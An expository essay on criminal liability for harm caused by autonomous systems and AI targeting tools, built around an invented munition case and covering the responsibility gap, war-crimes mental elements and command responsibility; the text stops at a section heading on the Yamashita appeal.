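# Criminal responsibility for harm caused by autonomous systems

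## What a criminal conviction requires, and where autonomous systems strain it

Criminal law, the law of war and moral philosophy all address whom a court may convict, if anyone, when an autonomous system causes harm that the criminal law forbids. An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and software agents that can break into a computer network without step-by-step instructions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) cites a UN report that one such weapon, the Kargu-2 drone, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. A decision-support system only recommends a target or an action for a person to approve.

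Any such system involves several people. The developer designs, trains or programs it. The deployer puts it to use, and the operator starts it, supervises it or can stop it. In an army, a commander also decides whether to use it. Courts have little difficulty when one of these people uses the system to commit a crime. Oimann gives the example of an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians. The hard cases are those in which a system does wrongful harm although nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. If no person meets the conditions of responsibility in such a case, there is a responsibility gap.

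### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. In 200 trials, an autonomous munition mistook civilian vehicles for military ones 6 times, a rate of 3%. An engineer's report put the rate at 10% at dusk. The commander received only a summary, which gave the 3% rate. An operator launched the munition at dusk, and it hit a minibus and killed nine people.

The 3% and 10% error rates could both be right. If all six errors occurred in sixty trials at dusk, the rate would be 10% at dusk and 3% across all 200 trials. Nobody in the story wanted the passengers dead, but somebody knew that the munition made errors much more often at dusk. A prosecutor has to find one person who both did enough and knew enough to be convicted.

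### Conduct and omissions

For most serious offences, the prosecution must prove a conduct element (actus reus), the act or failure to act that the offence forbids, and a mental element (mens rea), the state of mind the offence requires. If the offence includes a result, as homicide does, the prosecution must also prove that the conduct caused that result.

Wishing someone dead is no crime. There has to be an act, as Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, explains, or else an omission by someone with a legal duty to act. The duty matters a great deal. In England a passer-by who watches a stranger's child drown commits no offence, while the child's parent may be guilty of manslaughter. (Germany and France punish the passer-by too, but for a lesser crime.)

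In the minibus case, the launch is plainly an act, and so is an order to use the munition. Leaving the 10% figure out of the summary is an omission, and whoever wrote the summary is liable for it only if a statute, regulation or job gave them a duty to pass the figure on. The engineer did write the figure down. Whether the engineer also had to make sure the commander read it depends on what the duty was, and with new technology there may be no rule that settles this.

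### The mental element

Criminal offences require different mental states, which are usually ranked by how blameworthy they are.

| State of mind | What the prosecution must prove | What that would mean for the minibus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The person aimed at the forbidden result | Someone launched in order to kill the passengers |
| Knowledge, or indirect intent | The person had another aim but knew the result was practically certain | Someone knew that this launch would hit a civilian vehicle |
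| Dolus eventualis (civil-law countries) | The person saw the result as a real possibility and accepted it | Someone foresaw dead civilians and was reconciled to that |
| Recklessness (common-law countries) | The person knowingly took an unjustified risk | Someone knew of the 10% and launched at dusk without good reason |
| Negligence | The person fell below the care a reasonable person would take, usually by a gross margin | Someone who ought to have asked about dusk never did |
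| Strict liability | Nothing about the mind | The launch and the deaths would be enough |

In the English-speaking world, strict liability applies mostly to regulatory offences, and much of continental Europe rejects it in criminal law altogether. To convict someone over nine deaths, a prosecutor would normally have to prove some degree of fault.

Intent, the highest level of fault, is hard to establish with an autonomous system unless someone meant harm from the start. Intent involves both knowledge and will, and Sachoulidou doubts that the knowledge is there when the user cannot follow how the system reaches its decisions. Such a user may well have an abstract idea that something could go wrong, but it is doubtful that such a general idea can support a conviction for an intentional crime. The minibus case leads to the same conclusion, because a 10% error rate is alarming but far from practical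 certainty.

Recklessness looks more promising because it concerns risk, but the relevant knowledge is spread across several people. The engineer knew about the risk at dusk but did not launch the weapon. The commander could have forbidden the launch but knew only of a 3% risk, which was perhaps justified if the target mattered and the alternative was a less accurate weapon. The prosecution would have to prove separately what the operator knew. Leaving aside accomplices and the special rules for companies, a court may not combine one person's knowledge with another person's act to convict either of them.

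That leaves negligence, which Sachoulidou expects to cover most criminal cases involving AI. A person can be negligent without ever having thought about the danger, but only if they could have foreseen it in the circumstances, so negligence doesn't cover harm that nobody could have predicted. Programmers, manufacturers and lay users also owe different standards of care, and for many of these roles nobody has yet written the standard down. Industry helps to draft such standards, and Sachoulidou worries that they may end up being designed to lower industry's costs instead of ensuring the greatest care for people.

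The doctrine of permissible risk also limits liability for negligence. Societies allow cars and nuclear plants because they value the benefits, even though both will sometimes kill people. Someone who has taken every proper precaution is therefore not negligent if the remaining risk causes harm, and the victim has to bear that harm. A century of practice with cars has established how much risk is tolerable. No comparable practice exists for a munition that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in thirty-three, so a court would have to decide after the event how much risk was tolerable.

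### Causation

Courts usually test causation in two steps. They first ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. If it would not have, they then ask whether the harm is fairly attributable to that conduct, or whether something too remote or unforeseeable came in between.

The launch clearly meets the first test for causation, because without it nine people would be alive. It is harder to prove that the summary caused the deaths. The prosecution would have to show that the commander would not have launched the munition at dusk if told of the 10% figure. A commander under pressure might have launched it anyway, in which case the omission made no difference to the outcome.

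The second step is difficult because of the machine itself. Sachoulidou treats it as an intermediary, whose contribution counts only so far as a court can attribute it to a person. That link weakens as the system's output departs further from what its designer could envisage, and it may disappear entirely. Misidentifying a vehicle does not seem to be such a departure, because the trials counted that very error.

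The problem of many hands also arises when so many people contribute to a disaster that no one can say who is responsible for what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates it with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out each one's share of the blame. A responsibility gap in the strict sense is worse, because there would be no one to blame even if we knew exactly who did what.

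### Criminal, civil and state responsibility

Much confusion in this area comes from running together three kinds of legal responsibility that have different purposes.

Criminal punishment declares that the defendant did wrong. Because a conviction can take away a person's liberty and reputation, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Civil law makes a losing defendant compensate the injured person with money, and in common-law countries that person need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. State responsibility applies between states. A state that breaches an international obligation must stop and make reparation. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, so it can owe reparation without anyone identifying a guilty soldier. The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof for such claims, but in its 2007 judgment on genocide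 in Bosnia it required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges.

The relatives of the minibus passengers might receive compensation from a manufacturer or a government without anyone standing trial. Oimann disagrees with the writers who think this is enough, arguing that payment repairs a loss but does not reduce the victims' resentment. She draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who coined the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish but no one is a suitable target.

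### Matthias on machines that learn

In 2004 the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People answer for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from.
2. With an ordinary machine, control passes from maker to user by way of the operating manual. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is, since no one expects candles to do that.
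3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs. No manual can set out what it will do, and its maker cannot predict it.
4. Human supervision does not fill the hole, because the machine often has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow.
5. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.

It follows that people must either take the blame for things they could not control, which is unjust, or nobody takes it.

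The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Matthias supports with considerable engineering detail. In a conventional program, every line can be read, and any error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that no one can interpret directly. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so errors are part of the method. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall towards the minimum, but can't use that proof to predict what the lift will do on a given morning.

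Matthias considers the reply that makers can at least give statistics. He answers that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee against a particular error, so it is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility. The commander in the minibus case had a figure of this kind. Matthias seems to be right about intent, because a 3% error rate does not show that anyone chose this minibus. But he treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, and criminal law has offences based on risk. For a charge of recklessness, the error rate may be the best evidence, because it shows how large a risk the commander knowingly ran.

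A strong objection to the control premise uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows he may have a seizure, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. He has no control at the moment of the crash, yet few people would excuse him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares him to someone who deploys an autonomous weapon or travels in a self-driving car. They cannot tell when an accident will happen, but they know, or ought to know, what kind of accident to expect. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the harm was unforeseeable.

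The example works against Matthias, but it shifts the dispute to how precise foresight must be to support a conviction. A person with epilepsy knows something specific about his own condition, while every commander knows the general fact that weapons sometimes kill civilians. The difference between knowing an average rate of 3% and knowing that the rate is 10% at dusk could therefore decide the case.

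### Sparrow on weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war and drew a stronger conclusion, that armies should not use such weapons at all. He starts from the moral principle that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He also gives a practical reason, that war crimes trials cannot deter anyone if no one can be tried.

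Sparrow's test case is an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. He asks who could be held responsible. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong target, the buyer accepted that risk, and in any case an autonomous machine, by definition, may make choices its makers did not foresee. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, but if the machine really picks its own targets, the officer is blamed for decisions he or she did not make. Punishing the machine would require making it suffer, and it is hard to see how a machine could suffer.

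Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier is independent enough that the officer does not control what happens, but too immature to bear the blame. He thinks autonomous weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

This argument applies less to the minibus case than one might expect. Sparrow grants that if a weapon's autonomy means only that its behaviour is hard to predict, then using it is like firing long-range artillery, and whoever decides to fire is responsible for the shells that go astray. The hypothetical munition had no reasons of its own and misidentified a vehicle, so it is much closer to the artillery than to the aircraft that bombs prisoners. On Sparrow's own terms, then, the officer could be the defendant. Sparrow also allows for accidents. He objects to weapons that typically harm people without anyone being responsible, and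 a single case without a culprit would not prove that a weapon is of this kind.

In any case, his conclusion is about the ethics of using a weapon. Even if an officer is morally answerable for a stray shell, a court would still need to find one of the mental states on the ladder to convict the officer of a crime.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Oimann sorts the later debate by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are anything new, and whether anyone can close them.

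Whether autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap depends a good deal on what a writer thinks such a weapon is. Those who see a tool find no gap. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, for example, holds that human beings and weapons are on different levels, "subjects and objects", however sophisticated the weapon. Writers tend to find a gap if they see the weapon as closer to a soldier, with discretion of its own. Others say that responsibility only shifts, because someone further back always took a risk or contributed to the harm. Lay people seem to reason this way too. As a machine takes over more of the task, they blame its user less and the organisations behind it more.

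Oimann replies that these writers change the subject, because the claim about gaps concerns responsibility for a particular attack, not responsibility for designing a weapon badly. The point also applies to criminal law, where the name of the offence matters and convicting a developer of careless testing would not be the same as convicting them of killing nine people.

Several authors think responsibility gaps are not new, since human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody ends up answering. A related argument compares weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load and certain weather. If it fails within those limits, someone is to blame, but if a once-in-a-century storm sweeps it away, perhaps no one is. This is permissible risk again, and it has the same weakness, because somebody first has to set the limits, and an army that has tested a munition only in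 good light has not really set them for use at dusk.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller is among the sceptics who think the responsibility gap is overstated. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* goes further than most of them, attributing any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology. Filler argues that commanders who treat a machine's output as final have surrendered their judgment, and that those who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. In Filler's view, developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for using the system sensibly in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules around it.

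As a diagnosis of the minibus case this is hard to beat. The munition did not learn anything unexpected in the field. Its weakness at dusk was known and written down, and it dropped out of a summary. If there is a gap, an office made it. (Matthias may have moved in this direction himself. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023) he argued that anyone who wants to close the gap has to take on the big technology firms, along with people wealthy enough to disregard the rules.)

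Filler's account is incomplete as law, though. One of its examples is a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. She loses her command because command and responsibility go together, but losing a command is not a criminal conviction. A rule that convicted her merely for being captain would impose strict liability. Similarly, the commander who read "3%" may deserve to lose the post without being guilty of a crime.

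Better record-keeping does not solve this by itself either. Some authors hope that logs and explainable software will close the gap, but Oimann objects that they mistake a moral problem for a causal one, because a complete log shows who caused what but not whether it is fair to blame them. She is right about the hard cases, though a log might help more in the minibus case, where much of the dispute is about who had read which document.

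Sachoulidou argues that where the harm was truly unpredictable, the best course is to admit the gap in criminal responsibility and accept it. On this view, convicting whichever human happens to be nearest, only so that someone is punished, would use that person as a mere means.

### Putting the machine on trial

If no human meets the requirements for conviction, one option is to convict the system itself. The best-known proposal is in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010), which sets out three models. Under the "perpetration via another" model, the machine is an innocent instrument, like a child whom an adult sends to steal, and the person behind it is the offender. Under the "natural probable consequence" model, a programmer or user is liable for an offence that they did not plan but that was a natural and probable result of their actions. Only the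 "direct liability" model treats the machine itself as the offender, on the ground that it can satisfy both the conduct element and the mental element.

In the preface to a later book, Hallevy allows that perhaps no technological system should be criminally liable, "at least yet", but maintains that the existing definitions of criminal law lead to such liability unless someone changes them. For example, if knowledge means only taking in facts and processing them, a machine with sensors arguably has it.

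In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) carefully consider whether the law should punish an AI itself. They agree that criminal law falls short when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it and no human offender can be identified. They also think there is a coherent case for punishing the AI, partly by analogy with companies, which courts convict although companies have no minds. But they reject the idea because it would require radical changes to the law, and because modest changes to the offences that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better.

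Most criminal lawyers conclude that an AI system cannot be criminally responsible, because punishment expresses blame, and blame presupposes someone who could understand the norm and choose to break it. Sachoulidou adds that AI can perform only one or a few tasks. That claim is outdated now that a single model can work across many fields, but the argument about judgment and free will does not depend on it. Some scholars disagree with the majority. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whom Oimann discusses, points out that one can restrict what a system may do, or rewrite its code, and that it might learn from this. That is true, but engineers do the same with any faulty product, and nobody regards a recall as punishment. Simmler and Markwalder, in *Guilty Robots?*, expect the law's ideas of personhood and culpability to shift as robots spread. They may be right, but their prediction gives a court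 no rule to apply today.

A more practical version does not depend on guilt. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) starts from maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship and have it seized and sold when its owner is out of reach. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent does harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software. This might well work for an ownerless agent with money in an account, but it would only satisfy a claim. Like the sale of a ship, it would not involve a judgment that the agent was blameworthy.

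In the minibus case, even that would achieve nothing, because a munition has no funds to seize and this one was presumably destroyed in the explosion.

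## Charging the person who launches an autonomous weapon

Since the munition itself cannot be prosecuted, the obvious defendant in the minibus case is the operator who launched it. A murder charge is unlikely, because the law of armed conflict allows combatants to attack military targets and protects them from prosecution when they follow its rules. The prosecutor would normally have to prove a war crime, meaning a serious violation of that law for which a court can punish an individual. The two war crimes that fit best are attacking civilians and launching a disproportionate attack.

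### What the two war crimes require

Two treaties define these crimes. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extended the Geneva Conventions, and its member states must punish the gravest breaches in their own courts. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC). *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) compares the two treaties, which differ in the conduct and the state of mind they require.

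| Crime | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | Wilfully making civilians the object of an attack, and so causing death or serious injury | Intentionally directing an attack at civilians, whether or not it hurts anyone |
| Disproportionate attack | Wilfully launching an attack in the knowledge that it will do excessive civilian harm, and so causing death or serious injury | Intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will do clearly excessive civilian harm |

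The Rome Statute makes the conduct easier to prove because the prosecution does not have to show that the attack caused the deaths, which could be difficult if nobody can reconstruct how the weapon chose its target. But the state of mind it requires is harder to prove, and this matters far more.

"Excessive" means excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Soldiers call such incidental harm collateral damage (Dahl, 2017, *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)*). *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) draws on press reports to describe a strike in Gaza that shows how the crime might apply when AI is involved. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings.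 It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool's opacity would hardly matter at a trial over this strike, because the warnings concerned the buildings. The dispute would be about whether the expected harm was clearly excessive.

The minibus strike does not fit this crime well, because collateral damage normally comes from an attack on something military, and the munition hit nothing military. A prosecutor could argue that the expected harm included harm from misidentification. On the invented figures, a 10% chance of killing nine people averages 0.9 deaths per launch, and a 3% chance averages 0.27. But neither treaty specifies whether a court should use such averages, and both require knowledge that the attack *will* cause excessive harm.

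The crime of attacking civilians raises a different problem, because the operator was aiming at a military vehicle. Marta Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers almost the same case, in which a weapon programmed to hit a tank hits a bus full of civilians. She thinks the rule most at risk is the ban on indiscriminate attacks, those that strike military and civilian targets without distinction. Neither treaty makes a breach of that ban a separate war crime, so judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), and later at the ICC, treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds the fit awkward, because people who attack indiscriminately usually risk civilians' lives without aiming at them. The charge therefore depends on whether taking that risk is enough to commit the crime.

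### "Intentionally" and "wilfully"

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a circumstance, such as a target being civilian, means awareness that it exists. Someone who realises only that a bad result *may* follow does not seem to meet this test.

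The ICC's judges have not always read Article 30 so strictly. According to Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, a pre-trial chamber held in the Lubanga case in 2007 that the article includes dolus eventualis. The following year, in Katanga, the same chamber declined to rely on it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) takes Katanga as confirmation that neither recklessness nor dolus eventualis is enough. Bo and her co-authors agree that most scholars exclude recklessness, but they treat dolus eventualis as an open question. This is partly because lawyers dispute whether "intentionally" in the war crimes provisions means the same as "intent and knowledge" in Article 30.

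The ICTY read "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I more widely, to include recklessness but not mere negligence. The tribunal's digest, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), records this holding from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo between 1992 and 1994. The prosecution accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's inhabitants. Later ICTY judgments took the same view of "wilfully".

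Galić is an imperfect precedent for drone cases. The judges convicted him of spreading terror, which requires a specific purpose, and therefore dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians. They also said that the prosecution must prove the defendant was aware that the victims were civilians or, in cases of doubt, that no reasonable person could have believed them to be combatants. Unlike a sniper, the operator of an autonomous munition may never see the target, and it is unclear what "aware" means for someone who knew only that the munition sometimes makes mistakes. The judges did accept that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as attacks on civilians, which is probably a better basis for a prosecution.

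Even so, the choice between the two readings would decide most cases. Under both, a user who programs a weapon to kill civilians is guilty and a user with no reason to suspect a fault is not. Most of the remaining users know of some risk and launch anyway. Bo expects many failures to involve such users, because autonomous weapons are hard to understand and targeting is fast. They may be guilty under Additional Protocol I but, on the prevailing view, not under the Rome Statute.

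Bo does not think a wider reading would solve the problem, though. In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), she argued that risk-based standards would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But she conceded that even dolus eventualis would be too demanding in most cases where people and machines work together, because a person has to perceive a risk before they can accept it, and working with a machine changes what they perceive.

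### The operator at 3% and at 10%

Suppose first that the operator had seen only the 3% rate. The operator lacked direct intent, because they were trying to hit a military vehicle. They also lacked knowledge, since 97 launches in 100 would not go wrong in this way.

A prosecutor could argue that the operator was reckless, because the operator knew of a risk and took it. But the risk must also be unjustified, and the defence would say that every weapon makes errors and that the army had approved this one. Bo and colleagues point out that soldiers have to rely on other people's earlier decisions, and may assume that those people acted in good faith. The operator may have been negligent in launching at dusk without asking how the munition performed in poor light, but negligence is not enough for these war crimes under either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently,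 and others could use military discipline or their ordinary laws on negligent killing.

Suppose the operator had read the engineer's report and knew that the error rate at dusk was 10%. The operator still did not intend to hit civilians, and also lacked knowledge in the sense of Article 30, because nine launches in ten would avoid this error. A prosecutor at the ICC could lose the case even after proving that the operator read the report, understood it and launched anyway.

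Under Additional Protocol I, the same evidence could lead to a conviction. The prosecutor would have to show that a one-in-ten risk was unjustified, for instance because the target would still have been there in the morning or because a more accurate weapon was available. If the court applied dolus eventualis, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the operator had accepted the possible deaths. An operator who sincerely trusted that this launch would not cause any might avoid conviction. A negligence charge would matter less, since the operator had seen the danger.

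The weapon's manual may also be important evidence. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons are legal, and the results can appear in manuals. Bo and colleagues report the view that using a weapon outside the conditions its review approved can help prove intent or knowledge. If the manual restricted the munition to daylight, a launch at dusk would be good evidence of recklessness. It is harder to see how the launch would prove knowledge, because breaking the rule does not turn a 10% chance into a near certainty.

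A series of launches might support a charge where a single launch would not. If errors are independent, fifty launches at dusk, each with a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, have a 99.5% chance of at least one such error. Even at the 3% rate, the chance is 78%. Someone who planned all fifty at dusk, knowing the 10% figure, would know in any ordinary sense that the munition would hit a civilian vehicle at some point. The Galić indictment charged a whole campaign, so there is some precedent for looking beyond a single shot. Judges might not accept this argument for errors that nobody wanted, and it would apply more easily to the planner than to an operator who fired once.

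If the operator could have called the munition off, the prosecutor might also charge a failure to suspend the attack. Bo explains that most national systems would allow this charge if the operator had a legal duty to intervene. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to do so. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of that deletion. In any event, the operator must have been able to act, and may have had only seconds to do so.

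### Whether human soldiers escape as well

Heller, who is sceptical about responsibility gaps, would not be troubled by an acquittal for an honest mistake. He makes his argument in a 2023 article, to which Bo (2025) replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the gap that autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do, which would weaken the responsibility-gap objection.

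Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but argues that it is not inevitable. She says courts have heard few cases about the conduct of hostilities partly because the law focuses on intended harm and partly because states lack the will to pursue unintended harm. The word "mistake" can also hide failures across a whole organisation. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe analysts blaming commanders for unrealistic casualty estimates while commanders blame the information they received.

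She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller wants. An accuracy rate comes from a sample of test data and may not hold in new conditions. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states do not agree on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful in itself. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the system's output then influences what other people decide.

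Heller seems to be right about honest mistakes under current law. An operator who reasonably believed that the munition was safe at dusk is in much the same position as the soldier with the faulty missile. But the soldier in Heller's example avoids responsibility only as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction". An operator who had read the 10% figure did suspect it, so the comparison does not help them.

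Armies seldom know how often a particular soldier will mistake a minibus for an army truck, but they can measure a munition's error rate by testing it. Where recklessness is enough for guilt, that rate can show that the person who launched the weapon knowingly took a risk rather than made an innocent mistake, so some convictions might be easier to obtain with a machine than without one. Where Article 30 applies, the error rate is of little use to the prosecution unless it is close to 100%.

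When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so both sides were predicting what courts would do.

### Approving a machine's recommendation

Bo also objects that Heller's comparison of humans with machines misdescribes how armies use AI. Much military AI is in decision-support systems. The best-known examples are Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems used in Gaza.

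Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble Hamas operatives, based on signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with militants or changing phones often. People who scored above a threshold, which changed over time, became potential targets. Scharf and Bazzy draw on reports by *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet *Local Call* that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men and was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The reports rely largely on unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military has disputed them, saying its analysts examine each target independently.

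If the reports are accurate, the analyst who approves a target looks easier to charge than the operator of an autonomous munition, because the analyst makes a decision about a particular person. But the mental element is no easier to prove. Scharf and Bazzy observe that the analyst intended to strike the person marked, so the question becomes whether relying on the system was a reasonable mistake of fact. That test is too favorable to the prosecution for a charge under Article 30, because an analyst who honestly took a civilian for a fighter was not aware of the target's civilian status, however unreasonable the belief was.

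The Galić standard is stricter on the analyst. The test is what a reasonable person could have believed in the circumstances, and checking only that someone is male is a poor basis for believing that he is a combatant. The defence would answer that the system was right nine times in ten, so a reasonable person could rely on it. A court would have to decide whether a general accuracy rate is a reason to believe that a particular man is a combatant when nobody has looked at the evidence on him. A prosecutor would also need to find this wider standard in customary law or a state's national law, because Israel has not ratified Additional Protocol I.

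Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should, also makes recklessness harder to prove, because an analyst who relies on the system may no longer notice the risk. Bo and colleagues add that the bias, together with confusing interfaces and opaque design, can make negligence harder to prove too, because it may keep users from becoming aware of what could go wrong. Workplaces can also encourage the bias. One intelligence officer described pressure from above to "bring us more targets", and analysts who are allowed twenty seconds per name have little time to question the system's output.

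As with the fifty launches, the case for knowledge is much stronger against the planner who approved the use of the whole list than against the analyst who approved a single name. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 marked men would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though not necessarily killed. A planner who knew the error rate and the size of the list, and authorised strikes across it, could be practically certain that some strikes would hit the wrong men.

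### "Digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy want to hold all these people liable without abandoning fault, so they reject strict liability. They propose treating AI systems as a commander's "digital subordinates" and also propose a form of accessory liability based on Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, under which a person can be guilty of contributing to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons to the attackers but had not carried out the killings.

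Under this proposal, a court would treat the AI system as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator". Programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders could then be accessories if they knowingly contributed to its use despite the risk of unlawful harm. The proposal would not need a new treaty, which states are unlikely to agree on at present. It is also meant to remove people's incentive to stay ignorant of how their systems work.

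The analogy with Katanga fails because he helped a group of people who had a criminal purpose, whereas AI, as Scharf and Bazzy concede, lacks agency and intent. Software therefore cannot share a common purpose or have the guilty mind required of a principal offender. If the analyst and the operator also lacked the required intent, nobody has committed the war crime, so nobody can be an accessory to it.

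The required state of mind is a second difficulty. Article 25(3)(d) requires an intentional contribution, made either to further the group's criminal activity or knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who "should have known" that they were helping a system to bypass safeguards, which is a negligence standard. They see Katanga as a step towards a more flexible mental element, but Justice in Conflict cites the same case for the ICC's refusal to convict people for accepting a risk. Helping fighters while knowing what they intend is different from using software while knowing that it sometimes fails.

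In the minibus case the proposal would therefore fail at both error rates, because no group intended to attack civilians. It would succeed if, for example, officers agreed to bomb homes they knew to be civilian and an engineer lowered the system's threshold to give them addresses. But then the officers would be the co-perpetrators, and the engineer would be an ordinary accessory to their crime.

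## Command responsibility from Yamashita to Bemba

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, even if they took no part in planning or committing them. Judges built the doctrine in trials over massacres, rapes and prison camps, where the subordinates' guilt was rarely in doubt. Since 1945 they have argued about how much the superior must have known, and about what exactly a superior who did nothing is guilty of.

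### The trial of General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. Over the following months, troops under his command murdered, raped and tortured civilians and starved prisoners across the islands. The prosecution alleged more than 25,000 civilian victims in Batangas province alone. The American army charged Yamashita three weeks after he surrendered in September 1945. The charge alleged that he had failed in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" these crimes, but not that he had committed or ordered any of them himself.

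According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report, *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, the defence hardly disputed the crimes but argued that Yamashita did not know of them and could not have known. He had at first commanded only 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 troops on Luzon. His lawyers blamed the massacres in Manila on naval troops who had come under his orders about a month earlier, and then only for tactical purposes. He was 150 miles away at the time and had ordered his forces to leave the city. American attacks and Filipino guerrillas had disrupted his communications, and he testified that he eventually lost touch completely.

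The prosecutors answered that Yamashita must have known of such widespread crimes unless he had taken steps not to hear of them. They also compared him to someone in charge of a "dangerous instrumentality" who fails to take care that it does not hurt others.

Their direct evidence was mixed. Two Filipino witnesses said that Yamashita had ordered the whole population killed, but the supposed interpreter of one of the conversations denied that it took place. Yamashita's own chief legal officer gave more damaging evidence. He said he had told the general that many suspected guerrillas were in custody and that there was no time to try them, and that Yamashita "just nodded". Soldiers then executed about 600 people. Yamashita and his chief of staff denied receiving any such report.

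A commission of five American officers found Yamashita guilty on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to hang. They said it would be absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but that he may be criminally liable where such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control" them. They found that Yamashita had not controlled his troops as the circumstances required, without saying that he knew what the troops were doing.

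### The Supreme Court and the missing finding

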